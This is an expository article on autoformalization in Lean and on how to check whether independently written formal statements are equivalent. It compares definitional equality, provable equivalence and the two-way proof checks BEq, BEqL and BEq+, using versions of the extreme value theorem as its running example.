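# Checking whether independently written formalizations of one statement are equivalent

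## Why compare two formalizations of the same statement?

A formalization is a mathematical statement, or a requirement on a piece of software, rewritten in a formal language. Such a language has a fixed grammar and gives every well-formed expression an exact meaning, so a computer can check reasoning written in it. Mathematicians and engineers long made these translations by hand. When a program makes them, now usually a large language model, the task is called autoformalization. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues trace the term to 2018 work on mathematics in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025). In the 81 papers they surveyed, the target languages also include first-order logic, planning languages, and the temporal logics in which engineers state how a system should behave over time.

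A model can get such a translation wrong in a way that is hard to notice. The output may be grammatical, and a computer may even verify a proof of it, although it makes a different claim from the source. Such a statement is called a misformalization. No program can prove that a formal statement matches an English sentence, because the sentence has no formal meaning to reason from. But a program can try to prove two formal statements from each other, because both are in the same language. A formalization can therefore be checked against a second one written separately from the same source. Proving each from the other gives some evidence that both are correct, and failing to do so is a reason to inspect them.

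### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs, and which checks the proofs. A formal statement in Lean is an expression such as `∀ n : ℕ, n + 0 = n`, which means "for every natural number n, n plus zero equals n". A proof is another expression, called the proof term, and a component of Lean called the kernel checks only whether that term proves that statement. The kernel's logic is simple enough for other people to write independent kernels, which lowers the risk that a bug lets a false theorem through.

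Hardly anyone writes proof terms by hand. Users write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "find a library theorem that finishes the proof", and each tactic builds part of the term. Because the kernel checks the finished term, a faulty tactic can waste time but cannot make a false theorem pass, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

Proofs can also use Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which contains many proved theorems and definitions of notions such as compactness and continuity. A user who wants to postpone a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then accepts the theorem for the time being, and users can check whether a given theorem depends on a `sorry`.

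Lean first type-checks the statement. It looks up every symbol, works out what kind of object each part denotes, and rejects any expression whose parts do not fit, such as one that applies a function on the real numbers to a set of real numbers. Passing this check establishes only that the statement is well formed.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks on the proof's validity. The least strict is the pair of blue ticks that the editor shows once the kernel has accepted a proof. The next check lists the axioms behind the proof, which exposes any `sorry`, and the one after that replays the stored proofs through the kernel. In the strictest check, a tool named comparator builds an untrusted proof in a sealed environment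 and confirms that it proves exactly the statement in a file written beforehand in a trusted environment. All of these checks assume that the formal statement corresponds to its intended meaning, so even comparator would not catch a human error in the trusted file.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a page of guidelines for people who announce a proof, points out that anyone can write down a complicated formula, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, but the name doesn't make the formula the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib's maintainers have checked the statements of several famous results. For any other result, the Lean community wants a Lean expert to confirm that the statement matches the claim.

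### One theorem in four versions

A convenient small example is the extreme value theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints.) *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean translations of this statement, which appear here in slightly adapted notation as versions 1, 3 and 4. Version 2 is an added illustration.

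```
-- Version 1: faithful
∀ (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ),
  IsCompact K → K.Nonempty → ContinuousOn f K →
  ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

-- Version 2: reworded
∀ (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ),
  IsCompact K → K ≠ ∅ → ContinuousOn f K →
  ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

-- Version 3: nonemptiness omitted
∀ (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ),
  IsCompact K → ContinuousOn f K →
  ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

-- Version 4: quantifiers swapped
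∀ (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ),
  IsCompact K → K.Nonempty → ContinuousOn f K →
  ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exists", and the arrows between conditions mean "if … then". In version 1, K is any set of real numbers and f is any function. If K is compact and has at least one element, and f is continuous on K, then K contains some x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

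Version 2 has `K ≠ ∅`, "K is not the empty set", where version 1 has `K.Nonempty`. The two mean the same thing, and Mathlib's lemma `Set.nonempty_iff_ne_empty` links them. Such variation is common. Kudryashov (2019), in *nonempty sets*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, counted at least three ways of writing the condition in Mathlib's own files, and complained that related files used different ones, so people had to convert between them. Mathlib's documentation now recommends `s.Nonempty`, but language models and people don't have to follow the recommendation.

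Version 3 omits the condition that K is nonempty, which makes it false. The empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it, but it contains no x to satisfy the conclusion. This mistake is easy to make because the English sentence never states the condition, and a mathematician supplies it without noticing. Taken word for word, the sentence gives version 3. Mathlib's English description of its own extreme value theorem also leaves the condition out, while the formal theorem beside it includes the hypothesis `ne_s : s.Nonempty`.

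Version 4 keeps all the hypotheses but swaps the quantifiers in the conclusion. Version 1 requires a single x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y, while version 4 allows a different x for each y. Taking x = y makes version 4 true for every function on every set, continuous or not, so it doesn't establish that f has a maximum.

All four versions are well formed, so type-checking cannot separate them. Proving them does only a little better. A prover that succeeds on versions 1, 2 and 4 gives no hint that version 4 is the odd one out, and Mohammad and Sheikh consider this the likeliest kind of failure in practice for exactly that reason. A failed attempt on version 3 is a warning of sorts, though a weak one, since provers also fail on faithful statements that are merely hard. The same authors built a benchmark of roughly two thousand Lean statements, more than half of them altered by fixed rules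 so that the meaning changed. With false alarms held to about 3%, rejecting whatever failed to type-check caught 11.4% of the altered statements, and rejecting whatever a prover could not prove caught 41.2%. (These are the figures in the paper's results table; its abstract attaches the 41.2% to type-checking.)

Comparing the texts doesn't work either. Versions 1 and 4 consist of the same symbols in a different order, whereas version 2 contains symbols that version 1 lacks, so a count of shared symbols would place the wrong statement closer to the faithful one. Correct formalizations of one sentence vary in many more ways than this. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) lists variable names, the order of hypotheses, the choice of library definitions and the form of the conclusion. A comparison that isn't affected by such differences has to rely on proof. A two-way proof check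 assumes one statement and tries to prove the other, then repeats the attempt in the opposite direction. Which notion of equivalence this check should capture is a separate question.

### The number of statements to read

Someone who knows Lean and some analysis can sort the four versions in a minute or two, and for a single important theorem that is the right approach. But models now formalize large problem sets, whole textbooks and research papers, as Li and colleagues describe, and at that scale an automatic evaluator determines which outputs count as correct. The evaluator often also supplies the reward for training the next model or filters the training data. Suppose a training run produces eight formalizations for each of 100,000 problems. Reading them at one minute each would take one expert more than 13,000 hours, or between six and seven working years.

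Misformalizations do not appear to be rare enough to justify skipping the reading. In a pilot study of output from a strong autoformalization system on graduate-level analysis, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of the statements departed from the source in at least one respect, though the rate may differ for other systems and fields. Once version 4 is in a library under the name of the extreme value theorem, later authors may cite a triviality as if it were a deep result. Better provers do not prevent this, and they leave the statement as the more likely source of error. Li and colleagues cite a review in which experts examined one agent's formalization work and found it weakest at choosing definitions and better at filling in proofs.

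### With a reference and without one

Mensfelt and colleagues define formalization relative to an equivalence criterion, which states what it takes for the formal expression to preserve the meaning of the informal one. Because this criterion cannot be computed directly, they pair it with a computable approximation, called a validation criterion. Comparing a formalization with another one is one such approximation, and its quality depends greatly on where the other formalization comes from.

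In the easier setting, the task is to decide whether a candidate is equivalent to a reference, a formalization that people trust to be faithful. Benchmarks provide references with their informal problems, and so do large formalization projects, which often settle the formal statements of their main results before anyone starts on the proofs. With version 1 as the reference, a good check should accept version 2 and reject versions 3 and 4. If the reference contains a mistake, a candidate with the same mistake will pass.

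In the other setting, no reference exists, as is usual when a model translates a new paper or set of requirements, so all the statements are candidates. A program can still compare them with one another, group those it can link, and treat a large group as a sign that its members are right. With several samples of the extreme value theorem, versions 1 and 2 would ideally end up in one group, with versions 3 and 4 outside it.

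Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how independently the candidates were produced. The easiest way to get two candidates is to run one model twice. Mensfelt and colleagues point out that an autoformalization system need not be deterministic, so the same sentence can yield different outputs on different runs. But the two runs share everything the model learned. If it tends to translate word for word, both samples will lack the nonemptiness condition, so both will be version 3 and will agree. Two different models share less, though they may well have trained on much the same libraries and textbooks. A model and a person are the most independent pair, at least if the person did not start from the model's draft and the model did not see the person's formalization in training. Separate production doesn't guarantee separate errors in any of these cases, because both candidates translate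 the same sentence, and any translator is liable to omit a condition that the sentence leaves unstated.

### Counting the errors of a check

To measure how well a check works, researchers run it on pairs of statements that people have already labelled as equivalent or not. The counts below are invented.

| | Check accepts | Check does not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs | 57 | 43 (false negatives) | 100 |
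| Pairs that make different claims | 3 (false acceptances) | 97 | 100 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

A false negative is an equivalent pair that the check fails to accept, such as versions 1 and 2 if the check cannot derive version 2 from version 1. A false acceptance is a pair that the check accepts although the statements make different claims, such as versions 1 and 4. Recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the check accepts, here 57 of 100, or 57%. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent, here 57 of 60, or 95%.

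Li and colleagues observe that when an equivalence check serves as a training reward, false acceptances teach a model to produce unfaithful statements, while false negatives hold it back by penalizing valid rewordings. For a user who only wants to filter a large pool of candidates, false acceptances are much more harmful than false negatives, since more candidates are easy to generate.

Precision also depends on the mix of pairs. Suppose the same check, with the same error rates, is run on 1,000 pairs that make different claims instead of 100. It will accept about 30 of them alongside the 57 pairs it accepts correctly, so precision drops from 95% to about 66%. A benchmark's precision figure therefore applies to a new source of candidates only if that source produces misformalizations at a similar rate and of a similar kind.

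Coverage is the share of pairs on which a method reaches a verdict backed by a proof. The check in the table accepts a pair when it has proved each statement from the other. A failure to accept proves nothing, because the search may simply have run out of time. The check therefore covers 60 of the 200 pairs, or 30%, and the other 140 remain open. If another program proved that the statements differ in 20 of those 140 pairs, coverage would rise to 40%, while recall and precision would stay the same. The three false acceptances also count towards coverage. Their proofs are valid but don't show that the statements have the same meaning, because versions 1 and 4 are both theorems and a prover can prove either one without using the other.

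## When do two formal statements count as equivalent?

Whether version 2 of the extreme value theorem counts as the same statement as version 1 depends on which differences the comparison ignores. The strictest comparison requires identical text. Progressively looser ones require identity up to variable names, what Lean calls definitional equality, or provable equivalence. Each accepts every pair that the stricter ones accept, and more.

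### Text and names

A test for identical text usually ignores only spaces and line breaks, so it rejects a statement that calls a variable y instead of x. A bound variable is one that a quantifier or a function introduces, such as the x in `∀ x : ℕ, P x`. Renaming it doesn't change the claim, so `∀ y : ℕ, P y` means the same thing. Version 1 would likewise keep its meaning if its set were called S and its function g.

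Renaming a bound variable can change a statement's meaning if the new name already refers to something else. In the natural numbers, `∃ y, x < y` is true for any fixed x, but renaming y to x turns it into `∃ x, x < x`, which is false. Lean avoids this problem by storing each bound variable as a pointer to the quantifier that introduced it, so the names don't affect how it compares two expressions.

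### Equality by computation

Definitional equality also ignores differences that Lean can remove by calculating. Lean's language reference describes it as a relation that equates terms "modulo their computational behavior". The kernel computes with the two expressions until they match or no steps remain. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, describes each step. Applying a function replaces its variable with the argument, so `(fun x => x + 1) 5` becomes `5 + 1`. Unfolding replaces a defined name with its definition, so `K.Nonempty` becomes `∃ x, x ∈ K`. Evaluation runs functions on concrete data, and the kernel has a shortcut for arithmetic on numerals that turns `Nat.add 2 3` directly into `5`. Lean also treats `fun x => f x` as equal to `f`, and any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

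These steps are enough to match 1 + 1 = 2 with 2 = 2, an example from Li and colleagues. Lean unfolds the plus sign to `Nat.add` and evaluates `Nat.add 1 1` to 2, which makes the two statements identical. Li and colleagues also point out that x + y = z and y + x = z do not match. Lean defines addition on the natural numbers by recursion on the second argument: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. Lean can therefore reduce x + y only when y is written as zero or a successor. Here y is a variable, so x + y does not reduce, and y + x does not reduce either because x is also a variable. The two expressions are always equal, but proving this takes induction, and definitional equality does not include equalities that have to be proved as theorems.

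The verdict can therefore depend on how a definition is written. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, note that n + 0 is definitionally equal to n but 0 + n is not. The reverse would be true if Lean's addition recursed on its first argument. The problem is worse for real numbers, because Mathlib constructs them from infinite sequences of rationals and sums of reals do not evaluate to numerals. For example, 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 are not definitionally equal as real numbers (*Beyond Theorem Proving*, 2025).

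In the running example, version 1 is definitionally equal to a copy that spells out `K.Nonempty` as `∃ x, x ∈ K`. It is not definitionally equal to version 2, because the condition `K ≠ ∅` there unfolds to the implication `K = ∅ → False`, and computation cannot turn an implication into an existence claim. Proving the two conditions equivalent takes a short proof by contradiction.

Small changes in the wording of the test matter too. In *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) named the reference `thm_P` and the candidate `thm_Q`, then asked Lean to prove `thm_P = thm_Q` with `rfl`, the tactic for equations that hold by computation. This test accepted 36% of the correct translations of competition problems and 6% of those of undergraduate exercises, while requiring identical text accepted 11% and none. On the undergraduate exercises it also accepted two wrong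 candidates. In one pair, the reference stated that the permutations of the natural numbers form an infinite group, while the candidate stated this for the permutations of any infinite set Ω. In the other, the candidate called `wilsons_poly` irreducible without defining it, so Lean treated the name as a variable, making the statement a false claim that every polynomial with integer coefficients is irreducible.

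Both pairs passed because a theorem's name in Lean stands for its proof. The test therefore compared proofs, and Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Lean also filled in Ω and `wilsons_poly` with values that made the propositions the same. A test that compares the statements themselves would reject both pairs.

### Equivalence by proof

Two statements P and Q are provably equivalent when each can be proved to imply the other, written P ↔ Q, using any theorem in the library. This criterion accepts version 2 because a lemma links the two conditions, and it accepts x + y = z with y + x = z because addition is commutative. Requiring a proof of P = Q would be no stricter, because one of Lean's axioms, propositional extensionality, makes any two statements that imply each other equal.

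Counting two statements P and Q as equivalent whenever P ↔ Q is provable is far too permissive, because any two theorems already in the library pass. Suppose the library proves P. Lean's statement `True` has a trivial proof, so P implies `True`. `True` also implies P, because one can ignore the assumption and cite the proof of P. So P ↔ `True`. If the library also proves Q, then Q ↔ `True` for the same reason, and therefore P ↔ Q.

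Refuted statements collapse together as well. If the library proves ¬P, then P implies `False`, which is what ¬P means in Lean, and `False` implies P, because everything follows from a contradiction. So P ↔ False, and every other refuted statement is equivalent to P through `False`. Written out in Lean, the arguments are very short:

```
-- Any two proved statements
example (P Q : Prop) (hP : P) (hQ : Q) : P ↔ Q :=
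  ⟨fun _ => hQ, fun _ => hP⟩

-- Any two refuted statements
example (P Q : Prop) (hP : ¬P) (hQ : ¬Q) : P ↔ Q :=
  ⟨fun p => absurd p hP, fun q => absurd q hQ⟩
```

The underscore is in the place of the antecedent, the statement that each direction assumes, and shows that the proof never uses it.

Any two provable statements are logically equivalent. Li and colleagues give the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Mathlib proves these as `Nat.prime_five` and `irrational_sqrt_two`, so the complete proof that they are equivalent is `⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => Nat.prime_five⟩`. The proof is valid, and the two statements do logically imply each other, although nobody would offer one as a translation of the other.

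The same thing happens to versions 1 and 4 of the extreme value theorem. Version 4 can be proved using version 1, since the point where f is largest serves as the x for every y. But version 4 doesn't help find a maximum, so to prove version 1 the prover instead cites the extreme value theorem from Mathlib.

The table compares four statements with version 1. Someone who only needed a statement to make the same claim as version 1 would accept all of them except version 4, but none of the notions of equivalence gives that result.

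| | Version 1 with other variable names | Version 1 with `∃ x, x ∈ K` for `K.Nonempty` | Version 2 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | no | no | no | no |
| Identity up to renaming | yes | no | no | no |
| Definitional equality | yes | yes | no | no |
| Provable equivalence | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Version 3, the false one, is missing from the table because it counts as inequivalent under every notion. Assuming Lean's logic is consistent, a refutable statement is never provably equivalent to a theorem, so provable equivalence catches errors that turn a true statement into a false one. But under provable equivalence, version 3 would still count as equivalent to any other false statement, whatever its subject.

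### When provable equivalence still discriminates

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, give a more extreme pair, 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. They cite Anthropic's Lean formalization of the theorem, published in September 2026. Showing that the two statements are equivalent requires proving Fermat's Last Theorem, so no program could have done it without a formal proof of the theorem. Once the library contains such a proof, showing the equivalence takes a single line, even though the statements haven't changed.

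The collapse argument suggests a general limit, though these papers did not measure it. Once the library proves P, proving P ↔ Q is exactly as hard as proving Q, and once it refutes P, exactly as hard as refuting Q. Provable equivalence therefore distinguishes statements by their content only while neither can be settled on its own. Autoformalization benchmarks consist mostly of textbook exercises and competition problems, which are known theorems, so a sufficiently strong prover can settle nearly all of the reference statements.

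Provable equivalence is a safer test for open problems than for proved theorems, but it can still fail. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann Hypothesis holds exactly when a certain inequality about sums of divisors holds for every whole number above 5,040. In a library that contained his theorem, a candidate that stated Robin's inequality would be provably equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, even though it would be a strange translation of it.

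Mathematicians often discuss equivalent conditions without running into this problem, because a condition normally contains a variable. `K.Nonempty ↔ K ≠ ∅` must hold for every set K, and if the two conditions were unrelated, some K would satisfy one but not the other. A complete theorem statement has no free variables, so it is either true or false. The conclusions of versions 1 and 4 differ when read as conditions on K and f. For example, if K is the whole real line and f(x) = x, the conclusion of version 4 holds but that of version 1 fails. The complete statements, which include the hypotheses and quantifiers, are both true.

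### What an adequate notion has to do

An adequate notion of equivalence has to count rewordings such as version 2 as equivalent, but not different claims that happen to be true, such as version 4. Liu, Zheng and colleagues want an equivalence relation, which means that every statement matches itself, the order of the pair makes no difference, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. They also want it to agree with human intuition and apply in every area of mathematics.

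They describe definitional equality as an equivalence relation, but according to Lean's own reference it is only reflexive and symmetric, not transitive. Failures of transitivity are unlikely to come up in ordinary theorem statements, but a program that groups candidates by definitional equality can't assume that all members of a group match each other.

Agreement with human intuition is harder to define. Liu, Zheng and colleagues suggest that people regard two statements as equivalent when they can see the equivalence quickly, so the researchers look for relations that short proofs can establish. A short proof is not enough, since "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" are unrelated but have a very short proof of equivalence. Their method also restricts the tactics a proof may use.

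Intuition doesn't always settle whether two formalizations are equivalent either. Yu and colleagues give the example "f is a constant function". One formalization requires all values of f to be equal, and another requires some value c that f takes everywhere. For a function from the empty set to the empty set, the first condition holds and the second fails, because there is no c. Most people would call both formalizations faithful, and whether a check should distinguish them depends on whether the empty case matters.

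Yu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with ProofNetVerif, a dataset of 3,752 pairs of reference and candidate statements in Lean, which people had labelled for fidelity to the informal statement. They re-examined 1,127 pairs with a positive label, asking whether a single English sentence could faithfully describe both formal statements. They kept 787 and disputed 340. In one disputed pair, the reference states that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd natural number n, while the candidate states it for every odd integer. The informal claim "if n is odd, then 8 divides n² − 1" does not specify whether n is a natural number or an integer, so either version could be a fair translation. Two statements can therefore both be faithful to a loosely worded source without being strictly equivalent, and a check against one may reject the other for good reason.

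### The relation and the prover

The equivalence relation determines which pairs of statements should count as equivalent, and the prover determines how many of those pairs a program can confirm in the time it has. Under definitional equality, a better prover doesn't help with x + y = z and y + x = z, because a proof of commutativity doesn't count. Under provable equivalence, a better prover confirms more pairs that are rewordings of each other, but also more pairs that say different things and just happen to be provably equivalent.

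Yu and colleagues measured this with BEq+, a two-way proof check for Lean, on 2,236 ProofNetVerif pairs whose labels mark the candidate as wrong. BEq+ accepted 2 of them with its standard list of tactics, 4 with the help of Aesop, a proof-search tool for Lean, and 16 with the help of a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Even 16 is below 1%, and the model also raised the share of the 787 undisputed pairs that BEq+ accepted from 60.7% to 68.9%, so the tradeoff might be worthwhile for some uses. But the count with the standard tactics was low partly because the search failed to find some proofs, and a check that relies on a weak prover for its precision will become less precise as the prover improves.

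The checker in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), which compares a submitted Lean file with a reference file, uses definitional equality because any two true theorems would otherwise match. As a result, it rejects rewordings such as version 2. *ProofBridge* (2025), a system that translates informal theorems and proofs into Lean, tries `rfl` first and then allows a bounded amount of further proof. This accepts some rewordings, but the bound becomes part of the definition, so raising it can make two statements equivalent. Li and colleagues, with SemantEq, and Yu and colleagues, with structure-aware equivalence, instead define an intermediate relation before any prover runs. A stronger prover can then find more of the pairs that the relation allows without changing which pairs those are.

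## How does a two-way proof check work?

BEq, BEqL and BEq+ are two-way proof checks for Lean. Each takes two statements that type-check and writes them into one Lean file. The first statement has `sorry` in place of its proof, so Lean treats it as a theorem that later proofs can cite. The second is the goal, and the program searches for a proof of it with a limited set of tactics. If it finds one, it swaps the two statements and searches again. It accepts the pair only if both searches succeed.

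### The running example in both directions

Suppose version 1 of the extreme value theorem is the reference, `thm_P`, and version 2 is the candidate, `thm_Q`. The file for the first direction could look like this once the search has succeeded. (This file and the next are untested illustrations, not output from one of the three checks.)

```
import Mathlib

theorem thm_P (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
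    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry

theorem thm_Q (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K ≠ ∅) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  have h : K.Nonempty := Set.nonempty_iff_ne_empty.mpr hne
  exact thm_P K f hK h hf
```

The first line loads Mathlib. Each theorem lists its variables and hypotheses in brackets, with the conclusion after the final colon. This form means the same as the chain of arrows in the earlier versions but gives each hypothesis a name, such as `hK` for the compactness of K. The proof of `thm_P` is only `sorry`.

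The search has to find the last two lines. At that point, the set K, the function f and the three hypotheses of version 2 are available, and the conclusion remains to be proved. The `have` line adds the fact `h`, that K is nonempty. Its proof uses the Mathlib lemma that `K.Nonempty` holds exactly when `K ≠ ∅` does. The suffix `.mpr` selects the right-to-left direction of that lemma, which turns the hypothesis `hne` into the form that version 1 requires. The final line applies `thm_P` to K and f and supplies its three hypotheses. The result proves the goal, so `exact` finishes the proof.

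For the second direction the program exchanges the statements:

```
theorem thm_Q (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K ≠ ∅) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry

theorem thm_P (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  have h : K ≠ ∅ := Set.nonempty_iff_ne_empty.mp hne
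  exact thm_Q K f hK h hf
```

Here `hne` is the hypothesis that K is nonempty, and `.mp` applies the left-to-right direction of the same lemma to obtain `K ≠ ∅`. The last line applies `thm_Q`. Both proofs succeed, so the check accepts the pair.

A proof that cites the antecedent generally has to derive the antecedent's hypotheses from those of the goal, and the goal's conclusion from that of the antecedent. Versions 1 and 2 have the same conclusion, so only the hypotheses need to be derived.

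Version 3, which omits the nonemptiness condition, shows why the check needs both directions. Assuming version 3, version 1 follows in a single line, `exact thm_3 K f hK hf`, because a theorem about all compact sets covers the nonempty ones. Deriving version 3 from version 1 would require giving `thm_P` a proof that K is nonempty, which none of version 3's hypotheses provides. In general, checking only that a formalization implies the correct statement would let through formalizations that are too strong, and checking only the converse would let through ones that are too weak.

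### BEq

Liu and colleagues introduced BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence) in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*. BEq loosens definitional equality by letting a restricted set of tactics transform one statement before the comparison.

Let R be the set of permitted tactics, and let U(Q, R) be the set of all valid statements that those tactics can produce from Q. Write ∼D for definitional equality. The definition of BEq, written ∼B, then has three parts:

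```
T(Q | P, R)  =  a statement Q' in U(Q, R) with Q' ∼D P, if one exists
             =  ⊥ otherwise

P ←U Q       if and only if   P ∼D T(Q | P, R)

P ∼B Q       if and only if   P ←U Q  and  Q ←U P
```

The function T turns Q, when possible, into something that Lean can match with P by computation alone. Otherwise, T returns ⊥, a dummy that matches no valid statement. The relation P ←U Q therefore holds when the permitted tactics can get from Q to P, and BEq requires the relation to hold in both directions.

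If R, the set of permitted tactics, is empty, T leaves Q unchanged and BEq is the same as definitional equality. Adding a tactic to R can make more pairs equivalent but never fewer, so the choice of R determines how close BEq comes to provable equivalence. Liu and colleagues also argue that BEq is transitive, since a program can run the tactics that lead from P to Q and then those that lead from Q to S. This assumes that T finds a transformation whenever one exists. A real search makes a limited number of attempts, so it may link P to Q and Q to S but fail to link P to S.

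A tactic in Lean acts on a goal, which consists of assumptions and a conclusion. Any goal can be rewritten as the statement that the assumptions imply the conclusion. Transforming Q into P with tactics therefore amounts to proving P with Q as an assumption, and the program attempts this proof. It first calls `exact?`, a tactic that searches the available theorems, including Q, for one whose conclusion fits the goal and whose hypotheses it can fill in from the facts at hand. If P and Q differ only in the names of variables or the order of hypotheses, this call is usually enough.

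If `exact?` fails, the program calls InternLM2-Math-Plus-20B, a 20-billion-parameter language model built for mathematics. The prompt contains the two statements, five worked examples, the list of permitted tactics, and an instruction to use the antecedent at least once. The model writes eight candidate proofs by default, and Lean runs each of them.

The permitted tactics are `apply`, `cases'`, `constructor`, `exact`, `exact?`, `ext`, `have`, `intro`, `intros`, `rw` and `use`. Most of them rearrange a statement or fit a known fact to it. For example, `intro` moves a hypothesis into the list of assumptions, `rw` replaces one side of an equation with the other, and `use` supplies the object needed to prove an existence claim. The list excludes `by_contra`, which starts a proof by contradiction, and more powerful automation such as `simp`, Lean's general simplifier.

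Finally, the antecedent's name has to appear in the proof, because the definition requires a transformation of Q and a proof that never cites Q doesn't transform it. Without this rule, `exact?` could prove version 1 by citing Mathlib's extreme value theorem, whatever the antecedent was.

One of Liu and colleagues' own examples has the same form as the running example. Both statements claim that a finite group with an even number of elements contains an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. The antecedent writes the condition as `Even (card G)` and the goal writes it as `Fintype.card G % 2 = 0`, which means that the size leaves no remainder when divided by two. The proof has two lines:

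```
have hG : Even (card G) := by exact?
exact thm_P hG
```

In the first line `exact?` looks for a library lemma that connects the two conditions, and the second line cites the antecedent.

#### The test against human labels

Liu and colleagues tested BEq against expert judgement using ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises with reference formalizations in Lean. They took 200 formalizations that type-checked, 100 from an early version of their own system, RAutoformalizer, and 100 from OpenAI's o1-preview, and paired each with its reference. Four experts, three from computer science and one from formal verification, labelled the pairs separately and then discussed them until they agreed. They judged 70 pairs equivalent and 130 inequivalent. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for runs that allowed the language model up to 16 attempts in each direction.

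| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted (of 70) | Inequivalent pairs accepted (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional equality | 8 | 0 |
| `exact?` alone, both directions | 47 | 0 |
| BEq | 51 | 0 |
| BEq in one direction only | 56 | 22 |
| Majority vote by DeepSeek-V2.5 | 60 | 25 |

The last row shows a method in which a language model translated each statement back into English and judged whether the results described the same problem. The verdict was the majority of 16 such judgements. This method accepted more of the equivalent pairs than BEq did, but about three in ten of the pairs it accepted were not equivalent.

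Requiring the second direction removed all 22 false acceptances, but also five correct ones. The language model contributed less, adding four pairs to the 47 that `exact?` had already found. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a 20-billion-parameter model with a few examples in its prompt cannot handle the harder proofs. The restriction on tactics also made only a small difference. With every tactic permitted and proofs drawn by random sampling, BEq still accepted 51 equivalent pairs, but it also accepted three inequivalent ones. With beam search, a more systematic method that keeps the most likely partial proofs at each step, it accepted no inequivalent pairs even with every tactic permitted.

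BEq's precision in this test was 100%, but it accepted only 51 pairs, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. In a second evaluation, people judged about 580 more formalizations from three variants of RAutoformalizer and found no errors among the 234 that BEq had accepted, which lowers that upper limit considerably. However, these formalizations all came from one family of autoformalizers, and the prover was weak by current standards.

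### BEqL and BEq+

*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) kept the two-way construction but removed the language model. It was the preprint of *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2025), by the same group. The two checks it introduced, BEqL and BEq+, consist entirely of fixed Lean tactics. They are deterministic, so two research groups that use the same versions of Lean and Mathlib should get the same verdicts. They also run on ordinary processors, without the specialized hardware that a 20-billion-parameter model needs.

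The compute needed for each check mattered because the researchers wanted to study what happens when a model makes up to 1,000 attempts at formalizing each statement. For the 185 exercises in one half of ProofNet, that is up to 185,000 candidates before filtering, and each candidate that type-checks needs a proof search in each direction.

BEqL is the simpler check. It calls `exact?` once in each direction, and a direction succeeds only if the resulting proof uses the antecedent. This is BEq without its language model. BEq+ starts with the same call and then tries two other strategies. The preprint gives the algorithm for one direction in pseudocode, which works as follows:

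1. Run `exact?` as in BEqL. If it proves the goal by using the antecedent, stop and report success.
2. Try to match the conclusions. The tactic `apply` compares the antecedent's conclusion with the goal and, if they fit, replaces the goal with the antecedent's hypotheses. The tactic `convert` also allows a partial match and adds a new goal for each part that differs. BEq+ varies how deeply `convert` looks for differences, from level 0 to level 5. It then tries to prove everything that remains by applying a set of closing tactics repeatedly.
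3. Introduce the antecedent's conclusion as a new fact with `have`, and use the closing tactics to prove the hypotheses on which it depends. Then try to derive the goal from the new fact, again by simplification and `exact?`.

If all three fail, BEq+ reports that it could not derive the goal in that direction.

There are four closing tactics. `tauto` takes apart statements built from "and", "or", "if and only if" and "there exists". `simp_all_arith!` uses the hypotheses and linear arithmetic to simplify the goal and the other hypotheses. `noncomm_ring` proves algebraic identities that hold even when the order of multiplication matters. `exact?` may use any theorem in the library at this stage, because the proof has already cited the antecedent.

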